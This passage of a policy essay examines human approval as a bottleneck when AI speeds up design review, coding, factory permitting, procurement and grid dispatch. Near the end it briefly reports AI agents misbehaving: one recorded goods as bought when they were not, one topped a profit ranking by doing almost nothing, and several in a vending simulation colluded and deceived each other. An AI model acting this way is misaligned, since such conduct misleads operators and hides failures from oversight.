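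People keep sign-offs for themselves on purpose, and a sign-off by a machine would no longer be human approval. So the second half of Binder's reply, that he expects machines to take over the last tasks eventually, doesn't help with approvals.

Moving people would also be harder than the arithmetic suggests. The project manager could probably decide a case in ten minutes because they already knew the parts and the people from coordinating the project, which was the other 92 percent of the job. Someone who only approved changes would need longer or notice less. Dividing the cases among 30 approvers also adds work, because two changes that look harmless separately can conflict, and somebody has to see both. For these reasons I expect less than a 30-fold gain, though I know of no measurement of how much less.

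AI could also make each approver faster. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti spread innovation evenly over all tasks, when in practice inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks. Coey also objects that machines may help people with a task as well as replace them. If AI ran the tests and summarised each case so well that an approver needed two minutes instead of ten, capacity would rise fivefold, enough for another two doublings. The danger is that the approver would start rubber-stamping, accepting the summaries without examining the cases.

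### What happened when AI sped up programming

Software is the closest thing to a test, because AI now writes much of the code while people at many companies still review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. Developers proposed more changes than reviewers could handle. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Changes written by AI took about 22 percent longer from start to finish than other changes, and thorough reviews never returned to their earlier speed.

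So the company's review queue grew longer, and it also gave up part of its human review. Binder's argument would need human review capacity to grow in step with the developer time that AI freed, but it didn't. This is only one company, and it was under orders to produce more code, so a firm that rewarded reviewing might have done better. Still, reviewing code takes much the same skills as writing it, so workers should find the move from writing to reviewing easier than most such moves.

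AI help for reviewers hasn't clearly solved the problem either. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers whose teams had adopted AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up. Baolin and Harvey, in *Balancing AI tensions*, analysed comments that 1,110 Google engineers made in 2025 and found that when authors save time with AI, they often create extra work for reviewers, who still have to check every line. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) points out that if people must check every line, AI programmers can produce only as much code as people can read.

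*The End of Code Review* concludes that people should stop reviewing code, because AI reviewers catch a growing share of the defects while the cost of human review stays the same. Some evidence suggests that AI code is good enough to make this tempting. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared changes by five AI programmers with changes by people in popular open-source projects, and found that the AI changes were no more likely to show signs of security weaknesses. However, people chose the tasks and reviewed many of the changes, so the comparison can't show how the code would have turned out without them.

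### Whether approval prevents failures

DORA's *State of DevOps 2019*, a survey by a Google research programme on how companies deliver software, found no evidence that formal approval makes changes fail less often, which might have justified the delay. Formal approval here means approval by a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee that rules on proposed changes. Respondents whose organisations required it were 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers. The survey also found that extra approvals led to larger and less frequent releases, which failed more often. Changes piled up in a similar way for the weekly meeting at the car company and reached the purchaser all at once.

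The survey can't fully separate cause from effect, since a company with frequent failures may set up a board in response. DORA still recommends human approval. Its current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, advises companies to have a colleague of the author approve each change while the work is under way, use automated tests to catch errors, and keep the board for larger business decisions. Much of the delay seems to come from sending changes to people outside the team. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were also 1.8 times as likely to be among the best performers.

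Company records give a more mixed picture. *Implementing technology change*, a report by the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, examined over a million software changes that financial firms made in 2019. Boards approved more than 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms they rejected none all year. Major changes caused an incident 3.8 percent of the time, against 1.6 percent for all changes. Major changes are riskier to begin with, so their higher incident rate doesn't show that review failed. A board can also improve proposals without rejecting any, because people prepare more carefully when they know someone will ask questions. Emergency changes are stronger evidence that some checks add little. Firms hurried these through some of the usual checks, and only 1.5 percent caused a new incident, although the FCA notes that staff may have recorded some failures under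 the incident they were already trying to fix.

The same review found fewer failures at firms with long-established approval arrangements and at firms that made small, frequent releases. Both findings are correlations, but they suggest that a firm can keep human approval and still move quickly if each change is small. This may apply less well to physical products, because a software team can often undo a bad change in minutes, while a factory that has put a faulty gearbox into 10,000 robots has to take the robots apart.

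## Factory siting: permits when rivals build faster

A factory is harder to move than a design change is to reverse, so public authorities do most of their checking before construction starts, when a company that is refused loses little more than its plans. These checks can take years. Governments that want more factories and data centres have started to shorten them, and some companies have started building before the checks were finished.

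### What a new plant needs

A large plant in the United States may need all of the following approvals.

| Approval | What it protects | What has to wait for it |
|---|---|---|
| Land use or zoning | Neighbours, and the town's own plans | All construction |
| Federal environmental review | The public's chance to learn of likely damage and comment | Any federal permit, land or money the project needs |
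| Air permit for a large source | The health of people downwind | Construction, at least of the parts that pollute |
| Permit to fill wetlands or streams | Water, wildlife and flood protection | Earthworks in those places |
| Permit to discharge waste water | Rivers and drinking water | The discharge |
| Grid connection | Other customers' supply and bills | Drawing power from the grid |

The last two don't stop anyone from building, but they can leave a finished plant idle, which is the most expensive time to wait.

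The environmental review causes the most argument. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) makes federal agencies study a project's effects before they approve or fund it, but it doesn't forbid harmful projects. For the largest projects, the agency writes an environmental impact statement. The median statement finished in 2024 took 2.2 years, 28 percent less than in 2020, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). This period runs from the agency's public notice that it will prepare a statement to the final version, so it includes field studies, drafting and public comment. It excludes the company's earlier preparation and any later lawsuit, and it doesn't measure how many hours officials spent making decisions.

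Full environmental impact statements make up about 1 percent of federal environmental reviews, according to the White House's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025). A factory on private land that needs only local and state permits may have no federal review.

Queues for equipment and electricity can last longer than any of this. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* cites a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US that puts the wait for some large gas turbines at more than five years. In Texas, large users had asked the grid operator for 474 gigawatts by August 2026, more than five times the state's record demand. By September, 204 projects totalling 66 gigawatts had provisional approval and another 158 were under study, according to Jagran's *नई गवर्नर के सख्त नियमों से पहले SpaceX का बड़ा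 कदम*. UA.News' *SpaceX likely received first permit for a data center in Texas* reports that the head of the state's utility commission thinks much of the rest may never be built. Speculative applications slow real ones because engineers have to study both.

### Deadlines in Europe and early starts in China

The European Union sets permit deadlines for industries it considers strategic. Under its Net-Zero Industry Act of 2024, authorities have 12 months to decide on a factory for products such as solar panels or batteries, or 18 months if it can make more than a gigawatt's worth a year. For projects with strategic status, the limits fall to 9 and 12 months. The Critical Raw Materials Act, also from 2024, allows 27 months for a strategic mine and 15 for a processing plant. The Net-Zero Industry Act is openly competitive and aims for European factories to meet 40 percent of the EU's yearly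 needs for these technologies by 2030. These legal limits are weak evidence of how long approvals take in practice. The factory deadlines also exclude the time a company spends preparing its environmental report, so a project can meet its deadline and still take much longer from start to finish.

China's central government has pushed its cities harder. In 2019 the State Council extended to the whole country a reform with a target of 120 working days for all the approvals a construction project needs, down from an average of more than 200. Environmental officials have 60 days to rule on a full impact report after receiving it. Many cities go further and let a company start building as soon as it acquires the land. Officials examine the drawings while the land sale is in progress, then issue the land, planning and construction permits together. They may also have assessed the whole industrial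 zone beforehand, so each new plant doesn't need its own study of geology or flood risk. In return, companies often sign a promise to meet set standards, and inspectors later check whether they have.

Chinese authorities still approve new factories, but they mostly do so earlier in the process. Tesla obtained land for its Shanghai plant in October 2018, started building in January 2019 and delivered the first cars at the end of that year. The process is fast partly because the local government often prepares the land itself, wants the factory, and faces few lawsuits from residents. A country that copied the timetable without those conditions would probably not build as fast.

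### How the United States has loosened its reviews

In an AI strategy published in July 2025 and subtitled *Winning the Race*, the White House complained that environmental permitting made it almost impossible to build data centres and power plants fast enough. The same day, the president signed an executive order telling agencies to exempt more data-centre projects from full review and to offer them federal land. Two months later the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it would let companies build the non-emitting parts of a plant before they had an air permit.

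The White House Council on Environmental Quality, which had written common rules for environmental reviews since the 1970s, has repealed them. Its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the repeal final in January, leaving each agency to follow its own procedures.

The biggest change came on December 3, 2026, when President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. It keeps the existing limits of two years for a full impact statement and one year for a shorter assessment. According to National Law Review's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026), agencies taking part in a review must then generally decide on the remaining federal permits within 90 days. If an agency misses the review deadline, the company can sue to enforce it.

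Two years is only about ten weeks less than the 2024 median, although the clock can now start earlier. If every new factory in a robot-built economy waited that long, the country would fall far behind one that didn't make them wait. The law has a larger effect on what happens when a review is faulty. National Law Review's *Top Ten Things to Know About BAAJA* explains that a court would normally send the review back to the agency, which would have up to 180 days to correct it while construction continued. Foley & Lardner's *Congress Passes BAAJA* (2026) reports that opponents have 150 days to sue, down from as many as six years in many cases, and that only people who commented on the project and claim direct harm can sue under NEPA.

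The environmental group NRDC objects that this protects even an agency that skips the study. NRDC's *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers* cites a data centre on public land in Nevada, which a judge stopped after the government tried to rush it through. Under the new law, the judge could order the study but couldn't stop construction. The company would still need a permit, so human approval would remain, but the study meant to inform that approval could be finished after the concrete was poured.

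Supporters gave mainly domestic reasons for the law. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright said permitting was holding up more than a trillion dollars' worth of projects, and that others promised cheaper electricity and new jobs. House Speaker Mike Johnson's *House Passes Historic Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026) cites a permitting system that had been broken for decades. The 2025 strategy, in contrast, was explicitly about beating other countries. Competition has helped loosen the rules, but American politicians of both parties had wanted faster permits for pipelines and power lines long before the AI race.

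States have also acted, in both directions. Louisiana's utility regulator voted in December 2025 to let power companies skip a rule meant to make them look for the cheapest option. The only commissioner to vote no said the others saw the text minutes beforehand. Entergy, the local utility, has applied under this shortcut to build seven gas plants for a Meta data centre. On December 2, 2026, three citizens' groups asked a court to block the regulator's decision, due two weeks later, according to WWNO's *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (2026). The rule had protected electricity customers from overpaying, and they might not notice its absence until their bills arrive.

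Texas Governor Greg Abbott effectively stopped new data-centre connections in August 2026 and ordered a halt to their emissions permits in September, while the grid operator collected information on how the projects affected local communities. The state's environmental agency resumed normal reviews on November 16 and soon issued three air permits, one of them for a SpaceX power plant. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned on pausing new data centres and giving residents more say over where they go. A supplier of generators warned that other states were ready to take the projects. Texas paused even though it had many projects to lose, so competition alone doesn't determine whether a state delays them, but the pause on permits lasted only about two months.

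### Tesla near Berlin: building before the permit

Tesla announced in November 2019 that it would build a car factory in Grünheide, a small town in the forest southeast of Berlin, and planned to open it in mid-2021. It applied for the main environmental permit that December. German law allows a company to start work before the authority decides on a permit if the authority expects to approve it. The company must promise to pay for any damage and to restore the site if the permit is refused.

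The state of Brandenburg gave Tesla 19 of these provisional permissions in stages, from felling trees to installing machinery. In February 2020 a court stopped the felling for a few days, and in December it barred Tesla from clearing part of the site where protected lizards and snakes might be hibernating. In 2021 Tesla added a battery plant to its application, so the authorities had to publish the plans and hear objections again. That October, Elon Musk said he hoped to make the first cars in November or December.

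Tesla received the final permit on March 4, 2022, about 26 months after applying, and delivered the plant's first cars on March 22. The review therefore seems to have delayed the plant by a few months. If Tesla had waited for the final permit before it started clearing trees, and had then taken as long to build, the factory would have opened around the start of 2024.

Provisional permission saved most of two years without removing anybody's right to object, but each stage made refusal less likely. By early 2022 officials could hardly refuse the final permit, because that would have meant tearing down a finished factory worth billions of euros in a state that badly wanted the jobs. They could still impose conditions, and they imposed hundreds. Their most important judgement was the one they made in early 2020, with the least information, that approval was likely.

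The dispute over the factory's water supply shows the limits of this approach. On the day Brandenburg issued the permit, a court ruled that the state had acted unlawfully by letting a nearby waterworks pump more groundwater without properly consulting the public. The supply continued while officials dealt with the fault. The two environmental associations that brought the case, NABU and Grüne Liga, won a better procedure but no change to the factory.

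Tesla later wanted to clear more of the forest. Residents of Grünheide voted against the plan in an advisory ballot in February 2024, but the town council approved a smaller version in May.

### xAI in Memphis: running before the permit

xAI, Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, needed power for a data centre in Memphis sooner than the grid could supply all of it. After the announcement in June 2024 it brought in gas turbines. Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by lawyers for the company's opponents, says that the county had no permits on file when they asked that August. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. Aerial photographs in April showed 35, and heat images suggested that more than 30 were running.

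The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, threatened to sue in June. The company removed the turbines that its application didn't cover, and in July the county approved the other 15. The approval came about a year after the first turbines arrived and covered fewer than half as many as the site had at its peak. Opponents appealed, but in December the county's air pollution board dismissed the case as moot.

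By then the same dispute had started again across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI was building a power plant for its second data centre. The NAACP says in its complaint that the company installed 27 turbines there between August and December 2025 without an air permit. The state's environmental regulator had told xAI it didn't need one, because the turbines sat on trailers and were therefore "temporary" and "mobile". On January 9, 2026 the EPA said that even portable turbines need permits. Five days later xAI applied for a permit for 41 permanent turbines.

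Hundreds of residents came to a hearing on February 17, and according to the Southern Environmental Law Center, nobody spoke in favour of the permit. The state approved it on March 10, a week after the project came up at the White House (Wittenberg 2026, *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*). The review took 55 days, though federal law allows up to a year for a large new source of pollution.

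That permit covered only the permanent turbines. The trailers kept running, and the NAACP sued over them in April. In June the US Justice Department asked the court to end the case, calling the data centre "a matter of paramount national security" (Mississippi Today, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026). The company said in July that removing the unpermitted turbines would take a year (Campbell, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year*, 2026). By October there were 69 unpermitted turbines, and the state had let some run for five months beyond the usual 12 because the permanent turbines were late.

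Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the government couldn't dismiss a citizens' lawsuit under the Clean Air Act. On October 30 she rejected xAI's request to dismiss it and held that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. She did not decide in either ruling whether xAI broke the law. In November the state's permit board upheld the approval of the 41 permanent turbines after a two-day hearing (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). At the end of the month the government asked for permission to appeal the ruling that lets the lawsuit continue (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

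xAI ran turbines in Southaven without a permit because the regulator had told it in writing that none was necessary. A court found fault with the regulator's main reason 15 months after the first turbines arrived, and the turbines had been supplying power for most of that time.

The possible fine would not have changed this. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*. If the court counted one violation a day, the fine for a full year would be about $45 million. xAI has announced a $20 billion investment in Southaven, so the fine would add about 0.2 percent to its cost, a small expense for getting a data centre running months earlier. An order to switch off the turbines would harm xAI far more. The NAACP requested one in May, but the judge had not ruled on the request when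 she issued her October decisions.

The permit was a small part of the problem. If xAI had applied when it bought the site in July 2025, and the state had again taken 55 days, the company could have had permission by mid-September, but it would still have been short of permanent turbines. It used the exemption mostly to get around a queue for equipment, which faster permits wouldn't have shortened.

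### Whether the reviews are worth the wait

The Southaven dispute illustrates what an air permit is for. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*, the NAACP says the plant could emit more than 5,000 US tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which contribute to smog, and over 400 tons of fine particles. These are a plaintiff's estimates, and the state says the temporary turbines follow its rules. But a permit would have required somebody to check such numbers, and usually to demand better filters, before people breathed the exhaust, whereas a court can penalize pollution only after it has happened.

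The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends environmental review, also argues that reviews are rarely the main reason a project is late. It cites a 2011 Congressional Research Service finding that there was little data to show that they were. A lack of data is weak evidence either way. Wright's trillion-dollar figure is no better, because it counts projects waiting for permits without showing how many would go ahead immediately if they had them.

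Hurried reviews may also cause delays later. The R Street Institute (2021), which generally favours lighter regulation, found that agencies with short review times, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely to face lawsuits as other agencies. Agencies differ in the kinds of land and projects they handle, so speed may not be the cause. The 2026 law also weakens this argument in practice, because a company has less reason to want a careful review if a judge can't stop construction over a bad one.

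The best argument against the reviews is that they often take years and still don't give the neighbours what they want. In Southaven the state approved the plant three weeks after a hearing at which everyone opposed it, and in Grünheide the council partly overrode a local vote. Officials in both places had to hear objections, but residents had no veto. If the purpose of approval is to get residents' consent, most siting procedures fall well short of it. Sharing the gains may sometimes come closer to consent. Memphis decided in August 2025 to spend a quarter of the tax revenue from xAI on the communities nearest the company's sites. The money doesn't remove the pollution, but it gives the people who live with the plant part of what it earns.

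### Faster reviews for faster builders

AI could speed up the paperwork. The British government reported in June 2025 that Extract, a tool based on Google's Gemini model, digitised an old planning record in about three minutes in trials with local councils, compared with one to two hours by hand. But Extract only makes old maps and documents easier to search. Planning officers still have to decide each application. English councils normally have eight weeks for a small application and 13 for a large one, and much of that time goes to consulting neighbours and waiting for other bodies to reply. Software that summarised a thousand objections overnight would save officials days of reading, but people would still need just as long to find out about the project and write to the council.

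Robot builders would make that human part of the process stand out more. In his 2023 essay *Rapid Construction Techniques*, Vernon estimates that a hundred humanoid robots could build most houses in a day. He expects that a permit that takes a few weeks would then seem absurd, and that cities would come under heavy pressure to speed up. If houses took a day, only about one would be under construction at any moment for every 200 today, so he suggests that a city could send an inspector with each crew or have a small team watch the robots' video. Mistakes could be fixed on the spot. This would remove the wait for an inspector, but the number of inspectors would still have to grow once robots built more houses than people do now.

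Tesla's method of building during the review would also work less well if construction were faster. In Grünheide, the 26-month review overlapped with about two years of construction, so little of the review was left when the plant was ready. If robots had built the same factory in three months, it would have stood idle for nearly two years, or the state would have had to let it run on provisional permission. The second happened in Southaven, where the turbines were running long before anyone had settled whether they were legal.

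Approving whole areas in advance looks more promising, and China's zone assessments and the new American law both move toward it. The law lets agencies rely on a broad study of a region or a type of project for ten years instead of five, which saves much repeated work when a region changes slowly. But in an economy that doubled every year, industry could grow a thousandfold in those ten years. A study that found a valley's air and rivers could support one more factory would be out of date within months, so officials would need to limit how much anyone could build before a new review.

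## Procurement and output allocation: what is already decided without case-by-case approval

Officials approve a factory once, but it needs parts and materials every day it runs. Large companies long ago stopped asking a manager to approve each purchase, and some now let software choose what to buy and negotiate the price. Electricity grids go further and use an algorithm to set the output of each power station every few minutes.

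### How a large firm buys

An employee who needs something files a request. If the purchase is new or expensive, the buying department asks several suppliers for proposals and compares them. A manager whose spending limit is high enough then approves the request, and the buyer sends the supplier a purchase order. When the goods and the invoice arrive, the accounts department checks both against the order before it pays.

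Much of the delay comes from steps other than approving the spending. A security review of a new software supplier typically takes eight to ten weeks, according to an executive at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in Haranas's *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software, Adds Credit Card Checkout* (2026). PYMNTS's *Amazon Business Debuts New Procurement Tools* reports that in manufacturing, prices and delivery dates may change several times after the order goes out, and that buyers often copy the changes from emails by hand.

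Firms avoid most case-by-case approval for goods they buy repeatedly. A manager signs a contract that fixes the price and maximum quantity for a year, and the plant orders more whenever its stock falls below a set level. The manager is approving orders in advance, within limits, a practice much older than AI. Even if a person approved every repeat order, the plant could avoid delays by ordering earlier and keeping more stock.

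### How Amazon automated its buyers

For goods that Amazon sold itself, such as Tide detergent, a vendor manager used to forecast how much each warehouse would need, negotiate the price with the manufacturer and place the orders. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, describes how software took over these tasks. In 2012 senior executives began to ask whether people needed to do them. Ralf Herbrich, who joined that November to lead machine learning, found that textbook forecasting methods worked for perhaps 1,000 of the 20 million products Amazon had to forecast, and failed on goods that sold only occasionally. His team tested each new formula on the previous year's orders and compared its results with those of the human buyers.

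Once the forecasts were good enough, Amazon showed them to the vendor managers, who still made the decisions. In 2015 it named the programme Hands off the Wheel and told the managers to leave the work to the software. Executives set targets for the share of actions that should involve no person.

At first, a manager at Amazon could easily override the ordering software, for instance to order more of a product because its maker was about to advertise it. Later, anyone who did so had to justify it, and the push to automate made people reluctant to try, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018). The software's orders took effect without approval, but some overrides needed approval from a category manager, who ran a whole section of the shop.

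Amazon then automated price negotiation for its short sales, called lightning deals. Around 2016 it moved them to a website where suppliers typed in an offer and the software decided whether to accept it and how many units to buy. In a 2022 talk that Amazon Science summarised, two executives described a system that decided what to buy, how much of it and where to store it.

Most of the evidence that the software bought better is testimony. Elaine Kwon, a former vendor manager, told the Los Angeles Times that the software had better numbers. Herbrich said that a vendor manager once handled a few hundred products and now handles 10,000 to 100,000, but an Amazon spokesperson said he meant these figures only as an example. The newspaper also reports that one person on Amazon's marketplace team could achieve faster growth than 15 people on the retail side. That comparison doesn't test the buying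 software, because marketplace merchants choose and pay for their own stock.

The vendor managers who stayed became more like auditors, according to TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers*, another excerpt from Kantrowitz's book. When forecasts failed for some basic clothes, such as white socks, Herbrich ordered a review of the data. Amazon had 58,000 colour categories, many of them misspellings, and the forecasts recovered once staff cleaned up the list. One former employee knew of product categories whose staff had fallen from 12 to three in two years. Almost everyone he knew had moved to jobs developing new products and projects, and few of the people whose work was automated seem to have become approvers. Amazon describes reassignment as the programme's purpose, although its retail business also had layoffs in 2018.

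### What the measured trials found

*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that since October 2025 has reordered every product the Chinese online retailer Alibaba itself stocks on its Tmall site. The software manages over 100,000 products in about 20 warehouses, or more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. It typically reconsiders each combination every four or seven days, making between 140,000 and 250,000 decisions a day. If each decision took ten minutes to review, like the design changes at the car company, Alibaba would need 3,000 to 5,000 full-time approvers.

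Alibaba's staff set the software's objective instead. The software has to avoid both running out of goods and filling warehouses with goods that nobody buys, and staff decide how to weigh one problem against the other. In one version, cutting the share of days that ended out of stock by one percentage point counted as much as keeping goods in the warehouse for two fewer days. Staff enter these priorities in Alibaba's business system, which passes them on to the software's training.

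After a wide rollout in April 2025, domestic goods spent two fewer days in the warehouse and imported goods one fewer, with no detectable change in how often they ran out. Alibaba estimates that this saves about 13 million yuan a year in the cost of capital, on 5 billion yuan of stock. The comparison is with a simulation of Alibaba's older software, so it doesn't show that the new system beats people.

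Software can also fail to increase the reward it was meant to increase. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) reports three months-long trials at a large online retailer. The first new ordering policy cut stock by 15 percent but had no detectable effect on the reward. In the other two trials, a policy trained with a different model of how deliveries arrive raised the reward by 3.5 and 2.7 percent. The retailer could tell these results apart because it had kept its old policy running on other products.

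Two experiments with sellers of car parts tested whether human changes help. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, staff could override the software's decisions. Their overrides cut profitability by 5.8 percent overall, but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), staff could instead adjust the forecast that went into the software, and profitability rose by 4.9 percent compared with leaving the software alone. The experiments differed in other ways, but together with Herbrich's white socks they suggest that people add more by supplying information the software lacks than by correcting its answers. A person who can only accept or reject finished orders may therefore contribute little, even with plenty of time to review each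 one.

### Walmart's negotiating chatbot

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about 20 percent had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, reports that hiring more buyers to negotiate with these suppliers would have cost more than it gained. Walmart instead used a chatbot that negotiates in writing with the supplier's staff. In a three-month pilot with 89 suppliers, the chatbot reached agreement with 64 percent, or about 57, against a target of 20 percent, according to a summary by Packative, a packaging business. Walmart then extended the system to more than 2,000 suppliers.

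The agreement rate shows that suppliers were willing to deal with a machine, but not who got the better deal. The chatbot's maker, Pactum, says Walmart used it to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers, according to Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026). Longer terms let Walmart keep its cash longer while suppliers wait for theirs, which a program that measured only Walmart's terms would count as a pure gain.

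Firms with similar tools have made different choices about approval. According to MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, Walmart's system settles terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, while at the shipping company Maersk an expert approves the final agreement. Maersk's software still does the bargaining, so the expert only has to read the result.

### How a grid allocates electricity every five minutes

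Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, which leaves no time for a person to approve each change. In the organised power markets that serve about two-thirds of American demand, generators offer the grid operator a quantity of power at a price. A day ahead, software picks which plants should be ready, since a large one may take hours to start. It then sets how much each plant produces every five minutes, a process called dispatch.

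Write *p* for the output of each plant and *c* for the price its owner has offered. The software finds the outputs that make the total cost

*c*₁*p*₁ + *c*₂*p*₂ + …

as small as possible while total output equals demand. No plant may exceed its capacity or change its output faster than its equipment allows. No power line may carry more than its limit, and the flows must also stay safe if any single line or large plant suddenly fails.

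Suppose a city needs 120 megawatts. A distant plant offers 100 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour, and a plant in the city offers 100 at $50. The cheapest way to meet this demand is to take 100 megawatts from the distant plant and 20 from the local one, which costs $3,000 an hour. If the line into the city can safely carry only 70 megawatts, the software takes 70 from the distant plant and 50 from the local one, and the cost rises to $3,900 an hour. One more megawatt in the city would now have to come from the local plant, so the price in the city is $50 per megawatt-hour, while the price at the distant plant is $20.

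Nobody signs off on those 70 and 50 megawatts. Operators in a control room watch the results and can order a plant to change its output, for instance when a sensor gives false readings or a storm threatens a line. In an emergency they can call on reserves, ask people to use less power or have utilities cut some customers off. (Automatic equipment protects the lines themselves, because a fault can damage them before anyone could react.)

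People also approve the rules behind each dispatch. A grid operator that wants to change how its auction works must generally ask the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which normally has 60 days to respond. The old rule stays in force during the review, so the 17,280 dispatches over those 60 days go ahead without delay. Engineers follow reliability standards approved by the commission when they calculate how much power each line can carry. People also set penalty prices in advance to determine which limit the software relaxes first if it can't meet every limit.

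### AI agents with a budget

Companies are starting to give general-purpose AI agents the same kind of standing permission. In November 2026, AWS began letting customers set an agent's budget, choose what it may buy and specify which purchases need a person's approval (Shao, *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, 2026). An agent building a website, for example, can buy a month of a login service and test it, where previously it might have had to wait for approval. AWS gives speed as the main reason for the change. Customers can still require approval for every purchase.

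The agents spend under the same budgets and controls as the rest of the firm, according to Haranas, and AWS reviews the sellers. An executive at Vanta, which sells compliance software, told Shao that he expects agents to make many small purchases on their own, while people stay involved in deals of a million dollars or more. AWS and Vanta both gain if companies automate more buying, so their forecasts deserve some caution. The division they describe is the familiar spending limit, with agents making the purchases below it.

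Public evidence on how well such agents buy comes largely from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that lets AI systems run small businesses to find out where they fail. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card to run a shop, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that a little over $60,000 was left after five months, and that Luna priced a $25 book at $48. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* instead reports a $62,000 loss after four months. The shop lost money by both accounts, but rent alone is $7,500 a month, so the loss isn't a measure of bad purchasing.

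The ordering mistakes are easier to judge. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to the programmer Willison (2026). Andon Labs later switched Mona to a newer model. Mona then checked the stock down to the box, but most of the menu was unavailable when a reporter visited for Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Fortune (2026) found that another Andon Labs agent, which handled dozens of requests at once, lost track of several orders and recorded goods as bought when they weren't. These incidents aren't enough to calculate an error rate, and companies that use buying agents have little reason to publish one.

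The newest models did no better at starting businesses from nothing. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that began on November 30, 2026, in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All 15 lost money. Even the worst losses shown on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* were well within the budget; a business selling funeral programmes, for example, lost $503. Few new businesses make a profit in 77 hours, so the test is weak evidence of how an agent would buy parts for an established factory.

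The budget limits how much an agent can waste, but not the losses when it fails to buy something that is needed. When an ingredient was missing at the café, a customer had to choose something else. In a robot factory with a $1,000 spending limit, a missing $5 seal could still stop a whole production line.

### Who notices a wrong objective

At Amazon, Alibaba and the power grids, people approve an objective and limits, and software makes the individual decisions. This largely removes the queue for approval, because one choice about how to weigh empty shelves against idle stock can cover a million products as easily as a thousand.

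It also removes the person who would have looked at each order. That matters less when the result is absurd enough for someone else to notice. The staff in Stockholm noticed the eggs because they had to cook them, and Herbrich knew that white socks should be easy to forecast. A factory without workers would have nobody there to notice a bad delivery, so the firm would have to build in checks.

A wrong objective is harder to notice than a wrong order, because the software can achieve it perfectly and every report will look good. Andon Labs' test ranked models by average profit. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales and lost an average of $89 per business, but it came first because doing almost nothing lost the least money over so short a time. A manager who saw only the ranking would have picked it.

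People whose agents perform worse may not notice either. *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises* describes an experiment in April 2026 in which AI agents made 186 deals on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, and the agents' performance differed clearly, but the participants couldn't tell. In a separate simulation in which agents competed to run vending machines, some colluded and deceived each other. Such behavior can raise profits, so someone checking only the accounts wouldn't detect it.

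Each organised American electricity market has a monitor, independent of the traders, who checks bids and prices for signs of manipulation. In 2013 a JPMorgan subsidiary agreed to pay $410 million to settle federal allegations that it had used deceptive bids to get excessive payments for its power plants from the markets in California and the Midwest. The market software had applied its rules as written, and the monitors noticed the odd bids and alerted the federal regulator only after the payments had begun.

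### When there isn't enough for everyone

Minimising cost is an uncontroversial objective for a power grid on an ordinary day, because everyone gets the electricity they want and the algorithm only chooses who produces it. The objective is more open to dispute in a shortage, because somebody has to go without.

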